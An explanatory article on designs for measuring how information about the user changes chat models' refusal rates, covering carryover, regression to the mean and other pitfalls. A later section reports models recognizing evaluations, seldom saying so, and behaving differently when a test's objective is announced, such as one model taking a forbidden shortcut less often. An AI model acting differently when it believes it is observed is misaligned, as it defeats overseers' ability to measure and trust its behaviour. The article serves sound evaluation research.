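# Within-conversation and separate-session designs for measuring how personalization changes refusal

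## Refusal, personalization and the two ways of comparing them

Chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline some requests. Whether a model declines can depend on who appears to be asking. A question about medicine doses may get a guarded reply when it comes from a stranger and a direct one when the user has mentioned being a nurse. To measure this effect, researchers put the same request to the model with and without the information about the user, commonly in one of two ways. They can ask, supply the information, and ask again in the same conversation, or they can use two conversations and put the information in only one of them. The two methods can give different results because, in the single conversation, the model reads its own earlier reply before it answers again.

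### What counts as a refusal

The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the model declines the request, in whole or in the part that matters. The definition includes "the part that matters" because many refusals contain no sentence of refusal. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the reply describes liver damage and recommends a pharmacist but never gives a figure. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of the vocabulary that sets off refusals, would not count this as a refusal, because it requires a sentence in which the model itself declines and excludes silent redirection. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) does count a soft deflection without substance as a refusal, since the user has received nothing to act on. The first rule would also make a refusal of a reply that opens with "I can't give medical advice" and then states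 the daily limit, even though that reply answers the question. Under the definition used here, only the reply that omits the figure is a refusal.

Some researchers grade replies instead of sorting them into two categories. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records how much of the request a reply fulfils: none of it, a substitute that the model chose, some of it, or essentially all of it. For medical questions, *NodeSyn* (2026) separates replies that disclaim medical expertise but then give specific instructions from those that disclaim it and give only general information. The same label can mean different things in different schemes. A "partial refusal" in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) is a reply that helps while voicing reservations, whereas the "partial" grade in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* means that some of the content is missing. Replies with missing content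 result partly from design. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safe completion, an approach that aims to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest.

Software usually does the scoring, and it can misjudge replies that fall between refusing and helping. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the majority judgment of three human annotators on 89.5% of responses. The mismatches involved replies that asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help. If such errors are equally common for users with and without a stated profession, they mostly make a difference harder to detect. They are a bigger problem when the information about the user changes the tone of the reply. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental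 health vignettes in the voice of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers and 66% of replies to clinicians. This difference in caution is compatible with everyone getting the same information. Scoring the advice as a refusal would show a large effect of profession on refusal where there might be none.

Refusals can also come from safety classifiers, separate programs that run alongside several Claude models and can decline a request before the reply starts or partway through it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer then receives a normal response with a code marking the refusal, and sometimes no text. These cases should be counted because the user still doesn't get an answer, but a scorer that reads only the text will miss them.

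### Where the information about the user comes from

Personalizing context is text about the user that the model reads before answering. In the simplest case, it is part of the request. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which examines whether models yield to false medical claims, gives each simulated user a fixed opening phrase. The layperson mentions having read something online, while the nurse practitioner cites clinical experience. Users can also provide this information in an earlier turn, for example by mentioning a night shift on the ward and later asking about a dose.

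Products also supply such text without the user typing it again. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, from which the system selects what seems relevant to the reply. Custom instructions are standing guidance that the user writes once, in up to 1,500 or 5,000 characters depending on the plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, changes to them apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) get a similar effect from a system message, a block of instructions separate from the user's messages.

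Researchers can imitate stored memory in an experiment by adding a line of text. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) did this with four personas, including a user who had left school at 15 and one with dyslexia, and measured how often the answers lacked information that the user needed for a decision. The personas had little effect. The largest was a rise of 8 percentage points, for one model and a user with English as a second language. But a long memory raised the same model's rate of missing information from 16% to 40%, even before the researchers added any of the cues they were studying. These figures measure omission, so they don't transfer to refusal. Refusal studies face the same problem, though, because adding a profile changes both the amount of text and what the model can infer about the user. Comparing responses with a profile to responses with no added text mixes the two effects.

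### The transcript as the model's only memory

A chat model keeps no state of its own between turns. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software sends the model the whole transcript, including the model's earlier answers. The model then generates a reply piece by piece, assigning probabilities to possible next words and sampling from them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so every request has to contain the full history, though an optional beta feature stores the history on Anthropic's servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The earlier answers in the history don't have to come from the model, because the developer can write them.

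A model's earlier refusal is a piece of text in the conversation. A researcher can keep, delete or replace it, and the model's next reply will depend on whatever text is there.

A session is one conversation with its own history, which starts empty unless a memory feature fills it. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a software package for running psychological experiments on language models, lets researchers present many trials in one conversation, so that earlier questions and answers form the context for later ones, or open a new conversation for every trial. Duan and colleagues suggest using a single conversation for strict replications of human experiments and for studying how earlier trials influence later ones. They also complain that published studies often omit how earlier context might have affected the responses, which makes results hard to compare.

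Starting with an empty history is easy through an API and harder in a consumer app. ChatGPT's temporary chat ignores memories and custom instructions if the user selects the unpersonalized option, but OpenAI says limited safety-relevant context may still be used in rare, high-risk situations. This context includes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier conversations when there are signs of self-harm or harm to others. Most experiments will never trigger one, but questions about how much of a medicine is dangerous are close enough to these topics that the API is the better place to ask them.

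The API can also keep state outside the model. If a developer turns on Anthropic's fallback option, a request that a safety classifier declines goes to a second model. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model. An experimenter who adds the nurse's profession and repeats a declined request could therefore end up comparing two different models. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the option off or by checking which model produced each reply.

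### The quantity to estimate

Because the model samples its replies, the same request can draw a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. The effect of personalizing context on a request is therefore a difference between two probabilities. For request i,

d_i = P(refuse | context, request i) − P(refuse | request i)

where the vertical bar means "given that the model has read". The overall effect is the average of d_i across all the requests in the test set. Suppose a model refuses the paracetamol question in 30 of 100 fresh sessions, and in 12 of 100 when the session opens with the user's statement that they are a nurse. The estimate of d_i is 0.12 − 0.30, or −0.18: the statement lowers the chance of a refusal by 18 percentage points.

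Personalization can make refusal more or less likely. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) examined answers to questions about eating disorders and found that some models became more accommodating when the user claimed clinical authorization, while others became more restrictive. This was a qualitative reading of a subset of the answers, so it provides little evidence of how common each reaction is, but it is enough reason to analyze models separately. The effect can also vary between requests. If a user's profession makes refusal 20 percentage points less likely for one request and 20 points more likely for another, the average change is zero even though both effects are real. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly keeps a separate refusal rate for every combination of model, task context and personalization condition. For a given model and task context,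 the difference in refusal rates between personalization conditions is the average of d_i for that model on that kind of task.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use the same form for a broader question. They write a shift in a model's stated belief as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, c the text accumulated in the meantime and ∅ the absence of any such text. The model answers a set of questions, takes part in a debate or reads documents, then answers the same questions again. The shifts were large for some models. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety queries. When the same questions are asked twice, though, the formula is exact only if c contains the debate and nothing else. If the first question and its answer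 remain in the transcript, they are also part of c, and the shift includes any effect they have.

### One request under both designs

A researcher can personalize the dose question with the sentence "I'm a nurse on a medical ward." In a before-and-after design, the researcher asks the question, adds the sentence and asks the question again, all within one conversation. In a separate-session design, the researcher asks the question on its own in one session and after the sentence in another. The table shows the text that precedes each scored answer.

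| Design | Text before the answer without context | Text before the answer with context |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | dose question | dose question → model's first answer → nurse sentence → dose question |
| Separate-session | dose question | nurse sentence → dose question |

The middle column is the same for both. In the right-hand column, the separate-session design adds the nurse sentence and nothing else, so subtracting one refusal rate from the other estimates d_i. The before-and-after design adds the sentence together with an earlier asking and an earlier answer, and it estimates

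P(refuse | request i, first answer, context, request i) − P(refuse | request i)

This equals d_i only if the first request and its answer do not affect the second answer. Such an effect is called carryover, and there is good reason to expect some.

The before-and-after quantity is still meaningful. People do get a refusal, explain that they are a nurse and try again, and a study of how often this works should test that sequence. Whether a model treats a nurse and a stranger differently the first time they ask is a separate question.

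### What experiments on people have to do with it

Psychologists have argued about a similar choice for decades. A within-subject experiment puts each person through every condition in turn, while a between-subject experiment gives each person only one condition and compares the groups. Greenwald (1976) describes the trade-off in *Within-Subjects Designs*. People differ a great deal from one another, and comparing each person with themselves removes those differences. A within-subject experiment with k conditions can therefore often reach the same statistical power as a between-subject one with fewer than 1/k as many people.

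List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, shows the benefit of a within-subject design with bargaining data from sports card dealers. Six dealers each quoted a price to a man and to a woman. A between-subject design would use only the first quote from each dealer, and the women's average would be $1.67 higher than the men's. With both quotes from every dealer, the gap is $10, and we can also see that three of the six quoted the woman a higher price.

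This precision comes with contamination, meaning that earlier treatments affect later measurements. Greenwald describes a test of several drugs at 20-minute intervals, in which traces of one drug may remain in the body while the experimenter measures the effect of the next. A worker in a room with changing light may notice the changes, guess what the experiment is about and respond to the guess. Longer gaps between treatments help with the drugs, but they would not help with a chat transcript, because the first answer stays there word for word however long the researcher waits.

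A 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, which List retells, illustrates how much contamination can matter. Participants judged a car salesman whose lie about a car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who saw only one version, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. List refers readers to a 2012 article by Gary Charness, Gneezy and Michael Kuhn for a fuller discussion of such problems.

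Greenwald concluded that avoiding contamination matters more than statistical efficiency when the two conflict. He also rejected the idea that the between-subject design is the neutral standard, because receiving only one treatment is also a context. The experiment should resemble the situation the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Newspaper readers see trusted and distrusted sources side by side, so a study of persuasion may do better to show each participant both, and the same reasoning applies to the nurse who asks twice.

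List formalizes the older concerns as three conditions for a within-subject comparison. Every subject must have an outcome in every period, outcomes must not drift with time, and a treatment's effects must not persist into the next period. He calls the last condition causal transience and considers it usually the hardest to meet. The card dealers came close to meeting it because they dealt with hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to connect one buyer with another.

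A causal effect compares what the same subject would do at the same moment under two treatments, but with a person, researchers can observe only one of the two. They cannot return a participant to the state they were in before the first question, but they can do this with a chat model by starting a new session with an empty history. They can send the same request to the same model as often as needed, with and without the nurse sentence, and neither session contains any trace of the other. Each reply is a single draw, so estimating d_i for one request takes repeated sessions, and the provider must not replace the model partway through. Running both conditions over the same period guards against a replacement affecting only one of them.

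The terms used for human experiments become misleading here. A separate-session experiment resembles a between-subject one because no conversation contains both conditions, yet its data are paired if the same requests are used in both. The dose question and every other request in the set appear in both conditions, so each request takes the place of a subject, and the answers are not two unrelated groups. Some requests draw refusals from nearly every model and others from almost none. Comparing each request with itself removes that variation, as comparing each dealer with himself did, and usually makes the estimate more precise.

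## Asking before and after within one conversation

A before-and-after experiment also compares each request with itself, but both answers come from the same transcript. The researcher scores both and attributes the difference to the nurse sentence. However, the model reads the earlier conversation before answering the dose question again, so its first reply and the repetition of the question can also change its answer. If the model first refused because it didn't know the user's medical background, the nurse sentence supplies the missing information. If it refused to give doses to anyone, the sentence changes less. If it gave the dose, it can simply repeat it.

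If the researcher sends the nurse sentence as its own message, the model's reply becomes part of the conversation before the question is repeated. That reply might offer help with clinical questions, which may make a refusal less likely. Putting the sentence and the repeated question in one message avoids this.

### What the observed change contains

Let p(…) be the probability that the model refuses the last request in the parentheses after reading everything before it. R is the request, A the first answer, C the personalizing context, and N a neutral exchange on another topic that is as long as R and A together. The change measured by the design is then a sum of three differences:

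p(R, A, C, R) − p(R) = [p(C, R) − p(R)] + [p(N, C, R) − p(C, R)] + [p(R, A, C, R) − p(N, C, R)]

The first difference is d_i, the personalization effect. The second is the effect of asking later, in a longer transcript. The third is carryover, the effect of having this particular request and answer in the history instead of unrelated text. The sum is exact because the intermediate terms cancel.

In the earlier example, the model refused the dose question in 30% of fresh sessions and in 12% of sessions that opened with the nurse sentence. Suppose it refuses in 15% of cases when a neutral exchange comes before the nurse sentence, and in 25% when the first asking does. These last two figures are invented, but they show how the parts combine:

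−5 points = −18 (personalization) + 3 (position) + 10 (carryover)

The researcher would report that being a nurse hardly matters, even though a nurse who asks only once is 18 percentage points less likely to be refused. With different numbers, the design could just as easily exaggerate the effect.

The 25% is an average over two kinds of conversation. For example, the model could refuse the second time in 60% of the conversations that began with a refusal and in 10% of those that began with an answer, since 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25. The nurse sentence is the same in both groups, so the gap between 60% and 10% comes from what the model happened to write first.

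Chance is the fourth part of any observed change. In a single conversation, the outcome can only go from refusal to answer, from answer to refusal, or stay the same. A model that refuses 30% of the time will give two different outcomes in 42% of pairs of fresh sessions (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though nothing has changed. A single switch from refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. Running the conversation many times shrinks the chance part toward zero but does not reduce the effects of position and carryover.

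### A design with known faults

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, call this procedure the "one-group pretest-posttest design" and write it as O₁ X O₂, where O is an observation and X is the treatment. They include it among 16 designs for education researchers mainly as a "bad example", though they consider it worth using when nothing better is possible. They discuss five explanations other than the treatment for a change between the two observations, and each has a counterpart in a chat.

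| Threat | In research on people | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
| History: other events between the two measurements | France fell while students in a 1940 study were reading Nazi propaganda | Other text enters the transcript, such as a search result or a retrieved memory |
| Maturation: changes that come with time | Students get hungrier, more tired or more bored | The transcript gets longer |
| Testing: the first test affects the second score | People taking an IQ test for the second time gain up to three to five points on average | The model reads its own first answer |
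| Instrumentation: the measurement changes | Graders become stricter or more lenient between two sets of essays | The scoring software treats second answers differently from first ones |
| Statistical regression: extreme scores move back toward the average | Students chosen for their poor results do better on the next test without any help | Requests that the model refused by chance get an answer next time |

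History is the easiest of these to control. Campbell and Stanley accept the design for much physical science research, because a laboratory can exclude nearly everything except the treatment. A conversation through an API comes close to this, because only text reaches the model and the researcher can read all of it.

Maturation is also a narrower problem here, since the model doesn't get tired and its parameters stay fixed, but the accumulated text can still change its answers. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had models play clients with a set persona, and asked them about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They measured how much the meaning of the answers changed. Relabeling the speakers in the history from each model's own point of view, with the persona and the dialogue schedule unchanged, reduced this drift for all three models. So the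 way earlier text is presented can by itself affect a repeated answer. A study of this kind also has to keep the first questions and answers out of the history, because otherwise the model can copy its old answers and look more stable than it is.

The first test's influence on the second is probably a bigger problem here than in a classroom, because students forget much of what they wrote the first time, while the model's first reply stays in the transcript.

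For instrumentation, Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two sets of essays and grading them without knowing which came first. With software, this means giving the scorer one answer at a time. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, did this when auditing whether models that play professionals still acknowledge being an AI. The model that judged the answers was given neither the conversation history nor the name of the model that wrote them. This works less well for repeated requests. A second reply may consist of "My answer is the same as before", and a scorer can't tell from that sentence alone whether it is a refusal. The scorer needs the first reply too, which reveals the order.

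### Regression to the mean

A researcher testing whether a personal fact overturns refusals might repeat only the requests that the model refused the first time. This saves money, but it makes the refusal rate fall even if the personal fact has no effect.

In a hypothetical set of 200 requests, the model always refuses 100 and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. The researcher sends all 200, keeps the ones it refuses, and sends those again in fresh sessions with nothing changed.

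| Requests | Refusals on the first pass | Refusals when the researcher repeats only those |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the model always refuses | 100 | 100 |
| 100 that it refuses half the time | about 50 | about 25 |
| Total | about 150 | about 125 |

The refusal rate among the repeated requests falls from 100% to about 83%. If the researcher had added the nurse sentence to the second pass, the whole drop would look like an effect of being a nurse.

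This happens because chance decided which borderline requests the model refused on the first pass. The model was equally inclined to refuse the 50 it refused and the 50 it answered, and chance divides them again on the second pass. If the researcher repeats all 200 requests, the total stays at about 150, because the model now refuses about 25 of the 50 borderline requests it answered before. Campbell and Stanley also recommend reading such data backwards, from the second pass to the first. Of the 150 or so requests the model refused on the second pass, it had refused only about 125 on the first, which would suggest that it was becoming stricter.

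For any set of requests, the expected fall is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p, where p is the probability that the model refuses a given request. In the example, this is 0.125 / 0.75, or one sixth. The fall is zero only if the model handles each request the same way every time, and it grows with the share of borderline requests. A fact about the user also seems most likely to change the model's response to these borderline requests.

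A real effect can therefore look much larger than it is. Suppose the nurse sentence lowers the refusal rate for the borderline requests from 50% to 40% and doesn't change the rate for the others. Over all 200 requests, refusals drop from 150 to 140, or 5 percentage points. Among the 150 requests that the model refused at first, refusals drop to about 120, or 20 points. Most of that 20-point drop is regression to the mean.

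There are two simple ways to avoid this error. One is to select the requests using one pass and measure the baseline in another. About 125 of the 150 selected requests are then refused at baseline, and a further pass with nothing changed also gives about 125 refusals. The other is to repeat the refused requests with and without the nurse sentence and compare the results. This follows Campbell and Stanley, who compare extreme scorers in the treated group with equally extreme scorers in an untreated one.

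The example uses fresh sessions to exclude carryover. Within one conversation, the first refusal stays in the transcript and may make a second refusal more likely. This would offset some of the regression, and a researcher who sees only the total couldn't tell how much carryover and regression each contributed.

### The repeated request as an appeal

In a fresh session, "I'm a nurse on a medical ward" describes the user, but after a refusal it becomes an argument for the model to reverse the refusal. Most people would read it that way, and a model trained on human conversation may well do the same. If so, the design measures how the model responds to an argument rather than how it treats nurses.

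The direction of this effect is hard to predict. The model might accept the profession as the information it lacked, or it might become suspicious because the user mentioned the job only after being turned down. Campbell and Stanley illustrate the general problem with a film against antisemitism. Some viewers might enjoy it as a love story and miss the message, but not if they have just answered a hundred questions about their attitudes toward Jews, so the film might work only on people who took the test first. Yet the few experiments available in 1963 mostly found that a pretest either made no difference or weakened the treatment's effect. In one of them, children who took a spelling test first gained less from the spelling lessons. Asking beforehand therefore doesn't always inflate an effect, and for a chat model the direction has to be measured.

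If the model gave the figure in its first reply, it may treat the repeated question as a request for more detail or as doubt about its answer. The repeated question is an appeal only if the model withheld the figure the first time, so a refusal rate that pools all the conversations mixes appeals with something closer to follow-up questions.

Reporting results separately for conversations that began with a refusal and those that began with an answer introduces the same selection that produced the 17-point fall above. Refusals will tend to become less common in the first group and more common in the second, whatever effect the nurse sentence has. Each group needs its own comparison in which the researcher repeats the question without the sentence.

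### Whether the model recognizes the comparison

Asking twice can also reveal the experiment to the model. Users rarely repeat a question word for word with one new fact about themselves in between. Like Greenwald's worker in the room with changing light, the model may infer what is being tested, because the transcript shows which fact changed and which question stayed the same. In separate sessions, a request may still look like a test item, but no single transcript contains both conditions.

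Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice without a prompt.

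Unprompted recognition is harder to measure, partly because models seldom mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found remarks about being tested extremely rare in its tasks, and calls its count a lower bound because models may not mention that they recognize a test. Searching the second replies for such remarks would therefore catch only some of the cases.

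Anthropic has instead looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links these signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card hardly addresses how the awareness changed the behavior, or by how much. That is the more important question for a refusal experiment, because a model that recognizes a test but answers as it would have anyway doesn't distort the measurement.

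Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that run into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them its objective shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for the correct objective and an incorrect one. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports quick and tentative tests in which adding one line that announced a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the added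 line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

If knowing a test's objective affects a model more than knowing that it is being tested, the before-and-after design is vulnerable, because the model can infer the objective from the transcript. It might then grant the nurse's request because the experiment seems to call for it, or refuse again to appear consistent. This is an inference from other settings. These studies looked at agent tasks and general audits, where nobody repeats a request after adding a fact about the user. How often a model recognizes the comparison in a refusal experiment, and what it does then, has not yet been measured.

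### Several answers from one conversation

Researchers often ask a model several questions in one conversation. In the main part of Diep's audit, sixteen models each had 50 conversations under each of six instructions. Four of the instructions told the model to act as a professional, such as a neurosurgeon, and two were neutral. Every conversation contained the same four questions about the model's knowledge and expertise, in the same order, for a total of 4,800 conversations and 19,200 answers.

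The four answers in a conversation share a history, and Diep warns that they are not four independent replications. A model that has described its surgical residency in the first answer is likely to build on the story in the second. Treating all 19,200 answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. A standard approximation for the effective number of answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

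where n is the number of answers, m the number per conversation and ρ the correlation between answers in the same conversation. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an illustrative value, the 19,200 answers are worth 7,680. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 4,800, one for each conversation. Diep handles this by computing the uncertainty from whole conversations instead of single answers.

The question, its position and the accumulated history also change together, and better error bars don't solve that problem. Models acting as the neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in 3.8% of answers to the first question and 24.0% of answers over all four, so the last three must have averaged about 31%. The later questions may prompt more disclosure, or the earlier answers may have made it more likely. The data can't separate these explanations, and Diep doesn't claim that they can. The comparison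 between personas avoids this problem because each persona had its own conversations.

A before-and-after experiment on refusal keeps the wording of the question fixed, which removes one of these factors, but position and history still change along with the personalizing context. Testing more user identities in the same conversation adds to the confounding. If the researcher continues with "Actually, I'm a student" and asks a third time, the conversation already contains two earlier answers and now a contradiction about who the user is. Campbell and Stanley call this multiple-treatment interference and explain that it arises because the effects of earlier treatments usually can't be erased.

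### When the design fits the question

Greenwald's rule that an experiment should resemble the situation of interest applies to pretests too. Campbell and Stanley see little harm in a pretest for research on teaching, where students take tests all the time, as long as it resembles an ordinary classroom exam. By the same reasoning, the earlier refusal belongs in a study of users who explain who they are and ask again. The quantity of interest is then how much the explanation adds to simply asking again:

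P(refuse | request, refusal, context, request) − P(refuse | request, refusal, request)

In the invented figures above, the model refused again in 60% of the conversations that began with a refusal and continued with the nurse sentence, and it answered in the other 40%. If the model also answers in 25% of cases when the user just repeats the question, the profession accounts for 15 of those 40 percentage points, and asking a second time accounts for the rest. The 40% matters to a nurse who needs the dose, but a company that wants to know how a claim about the user's job changes its model's refusals needs the 15-point difference.

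In a study of appeals, the follow-up message should also read like something a user would write. Someone whose question has just been refused is more likely to write "I'm a nurse and I need this for a patient" than to paste the original question again. Natural wording reduces the researcher's control somewhat, because the request changes along with the context, but it is more realistic and looks less like a test. The comparison message can be worded just as naturally, for example "Please, I really need to know."

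The same sequence can occur in a product without the user arguing in the chat. Because ChatGPT applies changes in custom instructions to existing conversations, a user can get a refusal, add "nurse" to the settings and repeat the question in the same chat. The model's context then contains both its earlier refusal and a profile that was absent when it refused. To measure how the model responds in this situation, a researcher has to keep the refusal in the transcript.

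## How an earlier answer changes later refusals

The result of a before-and-after experiment depends on how strongly one reply affects the next. Two 2026 studies measured this effect for refusals. One tracked refusals through long conversations made of test questions, and the other placed the same request after different opening exchanges. Neither studied personalization, but they give an idea of how large the effect can be and whether a researcher could correct for it.

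### Counting refusals in a row

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, took their refusal questions from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of requests that a cautious model should mostly decline. They ordered each collection so that neighboring questions were close in meaning, cut the list into slices, and asked a model the questions in each slice in order within a single conversation. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each collection on each of three open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download): Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models always chose the most probable next word, so sampling added no randomness.

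Simhi and colleagues then labeled each reply as a refusal or an answer and counted how often each kind followed the other. This treats the conversation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Averaged over the three models, the transition matrix for SORRY-Bench was:

| Previous reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is an answer |
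|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two entries in which the state stays the same, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If earlier replies had no bearing on later ones, both rows would be identical. A model that refuses 70% of requests would refuse 70% of them after a refusal and 70% after an answer, and the trace would be 0.70 + 0.30 = 1. A trace of 2 means that the model never switches, and a trace of 0 means that it switches every time. Subtracting 1 gives a quantity that is easier to interpret:

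trace − 1 = P(refuse | refused before) − P(refuse | answered before)

For SORRY-Bench, the gap is 0.90 − 0.33, or 57 percentage points. For Do-Not-Answer, the trace is 1.59, and subtracting 1 gives a gap of 59 points. If the chain describes the conversation well, the gap also determines how fast the earlier answer's influence fades. For SORRY-Bench, the gap is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, so it shrinks from 57 points after one turn to about 32 after two and 19 after three.

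Refusal persisted more than the other behaviors in the study. The traces were 1.12 and 1.13 for wrong answers to factual questions, and 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The latest reply had the most influence, and replies two and three turns back had less. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were no longer related, the refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04.

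### Similar questions also get similar replies

The ordering may explain some or all of the 57-point gap, because it puts similar requests next to each other, and a model is likely to treat similar requests alike even if it ignores its earlier replies. If the earlier replies did cause a gap that large, it would invalidate most before-and-after experiments.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half of the topics and 10% on the other half, regardless of its earlier replies. If it has just refused a request, the topic has a 90% chance of being a strict one, so the chance that it refuses the next request on the same topic is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After an answer, the chance of a refusal is 0.18, so the chance of another answer is also 0.82. The trace is therefore 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, higher than either value in the study, even though this model has no carryover. Shuffling the topics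 lowers the trace to 1, because the previous reply is then unrelated to the next topic.

So we would see the drop after shuffling even if there were no carryover, which means it doesn't show that carryover depends on a coherent topic. The latest turn would also seem to have a stronger influence without carryover, because the previous question is usually the one most similar to the current question.

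Simhi and colleagues ran a check, on Llama only, that deals with most of this. They shortened the list of questions to 200, so that the same question came up in many conversations, and kept only those that had appeared both after a refusal and after an answer. With the question held fixed, differences between topics can't produce the gap. The probabilities of refusing after a refusal and of answering after an answer sum to about 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer, so a previous refusal, compared with a previous answer, raised the chance of another refusal by about 17 and 5 points.

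The row labels in the table for this check appear to be swapped, because each row's values resemble those under the opposite label in the main results. If so, Llama refused the SORRY-Bench questions 73% of the time after a refusal and 56% after an answer, a gap of 17 points. With the labels as printed, the rates would be 44% and 27%, which is also a gap of 17 points.

These gaps are much smaller than 57 and 59 points, though the comparison is rough because the larger figures are averages over three models. The smaller gaps have no error bars, and a trace of 1.05 may be hard to distinguish from 1. The check also fixes only the current question, not the rest of the conversation, so a difference could come from what the user asked earlier rather than from the model's replies.

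Other details of the setup affect the size of the traces. Every conversation opened with a written example in which the assistant refused a request, so none was free of earlier refusals. The scoring software identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot", but its list included "do not", which can also appear in ordinary advice. If it mislabels advice on one topic as a refusal several times in a row, refusals look more persistent than they are. A manual review of 900 replies across all the behaviors found that 6.5% had the wrong label.

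The clearest evidence that history matters comes from questions that came up more than once. Llama refused in one conversation and answered in another for 9.7% of those from SORRY-Bench and 16.4% of those from Do-Not-Answer. The model always chose the most probable word, which rules out random sampling, so the earlier conversation must have made the difference in nearly all of these cases. The shares were similar in the shuffled conversations, at 7.7% and 17.4%.

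These results all come from fairly small open models. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for wrong answers and sycophancy, but not for refusal, because the companies' filters intercept some requests before the model can reply.

### One request after different openings

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) covers commercial models. It studies a persuasion technique, but its control conditions measure how an earlier exchange affects the response to a later request. Jordan sent 60 requests to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 10 times in each condition, each time in a new conversation. Each request asked for a single negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Two models from other companies judged each reply,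 which counted as compliance only if both agreed that it provided what the user had asked for.

Every condition ended with the same request. In one, the user sent only that request. In another, the user first asked a neutral factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answered it. In a third, the user first made an extreme request on an unrelated topic, which the model was expected to refuse. Jordan measured direct compliance once for each comparison, so the table gives two values for it.

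| Model | Asked directly | After an answered neutral question | Asked directly, second run | After an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 30.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 59.2% | 35.3% |
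| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 45.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 13.8% | 2.0% |

An earlier neutral question and its answer lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The pooled estimate is a drop of 17.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The drop was statistically significant on seven models. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied so rarely to begin with that their compliance had little room to fall. By contrast, repeating the whole measurement of direct compliance changed the result by at most 2.1 points on any model.

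This is similar to the position effect in the before-and-after design, which was 3 points in the invented example. Jordan's neutral questions show that an exchange with nothing objectionable in it can have a large effect, although they don't isolate the effect of position because they shared a topic with the request.

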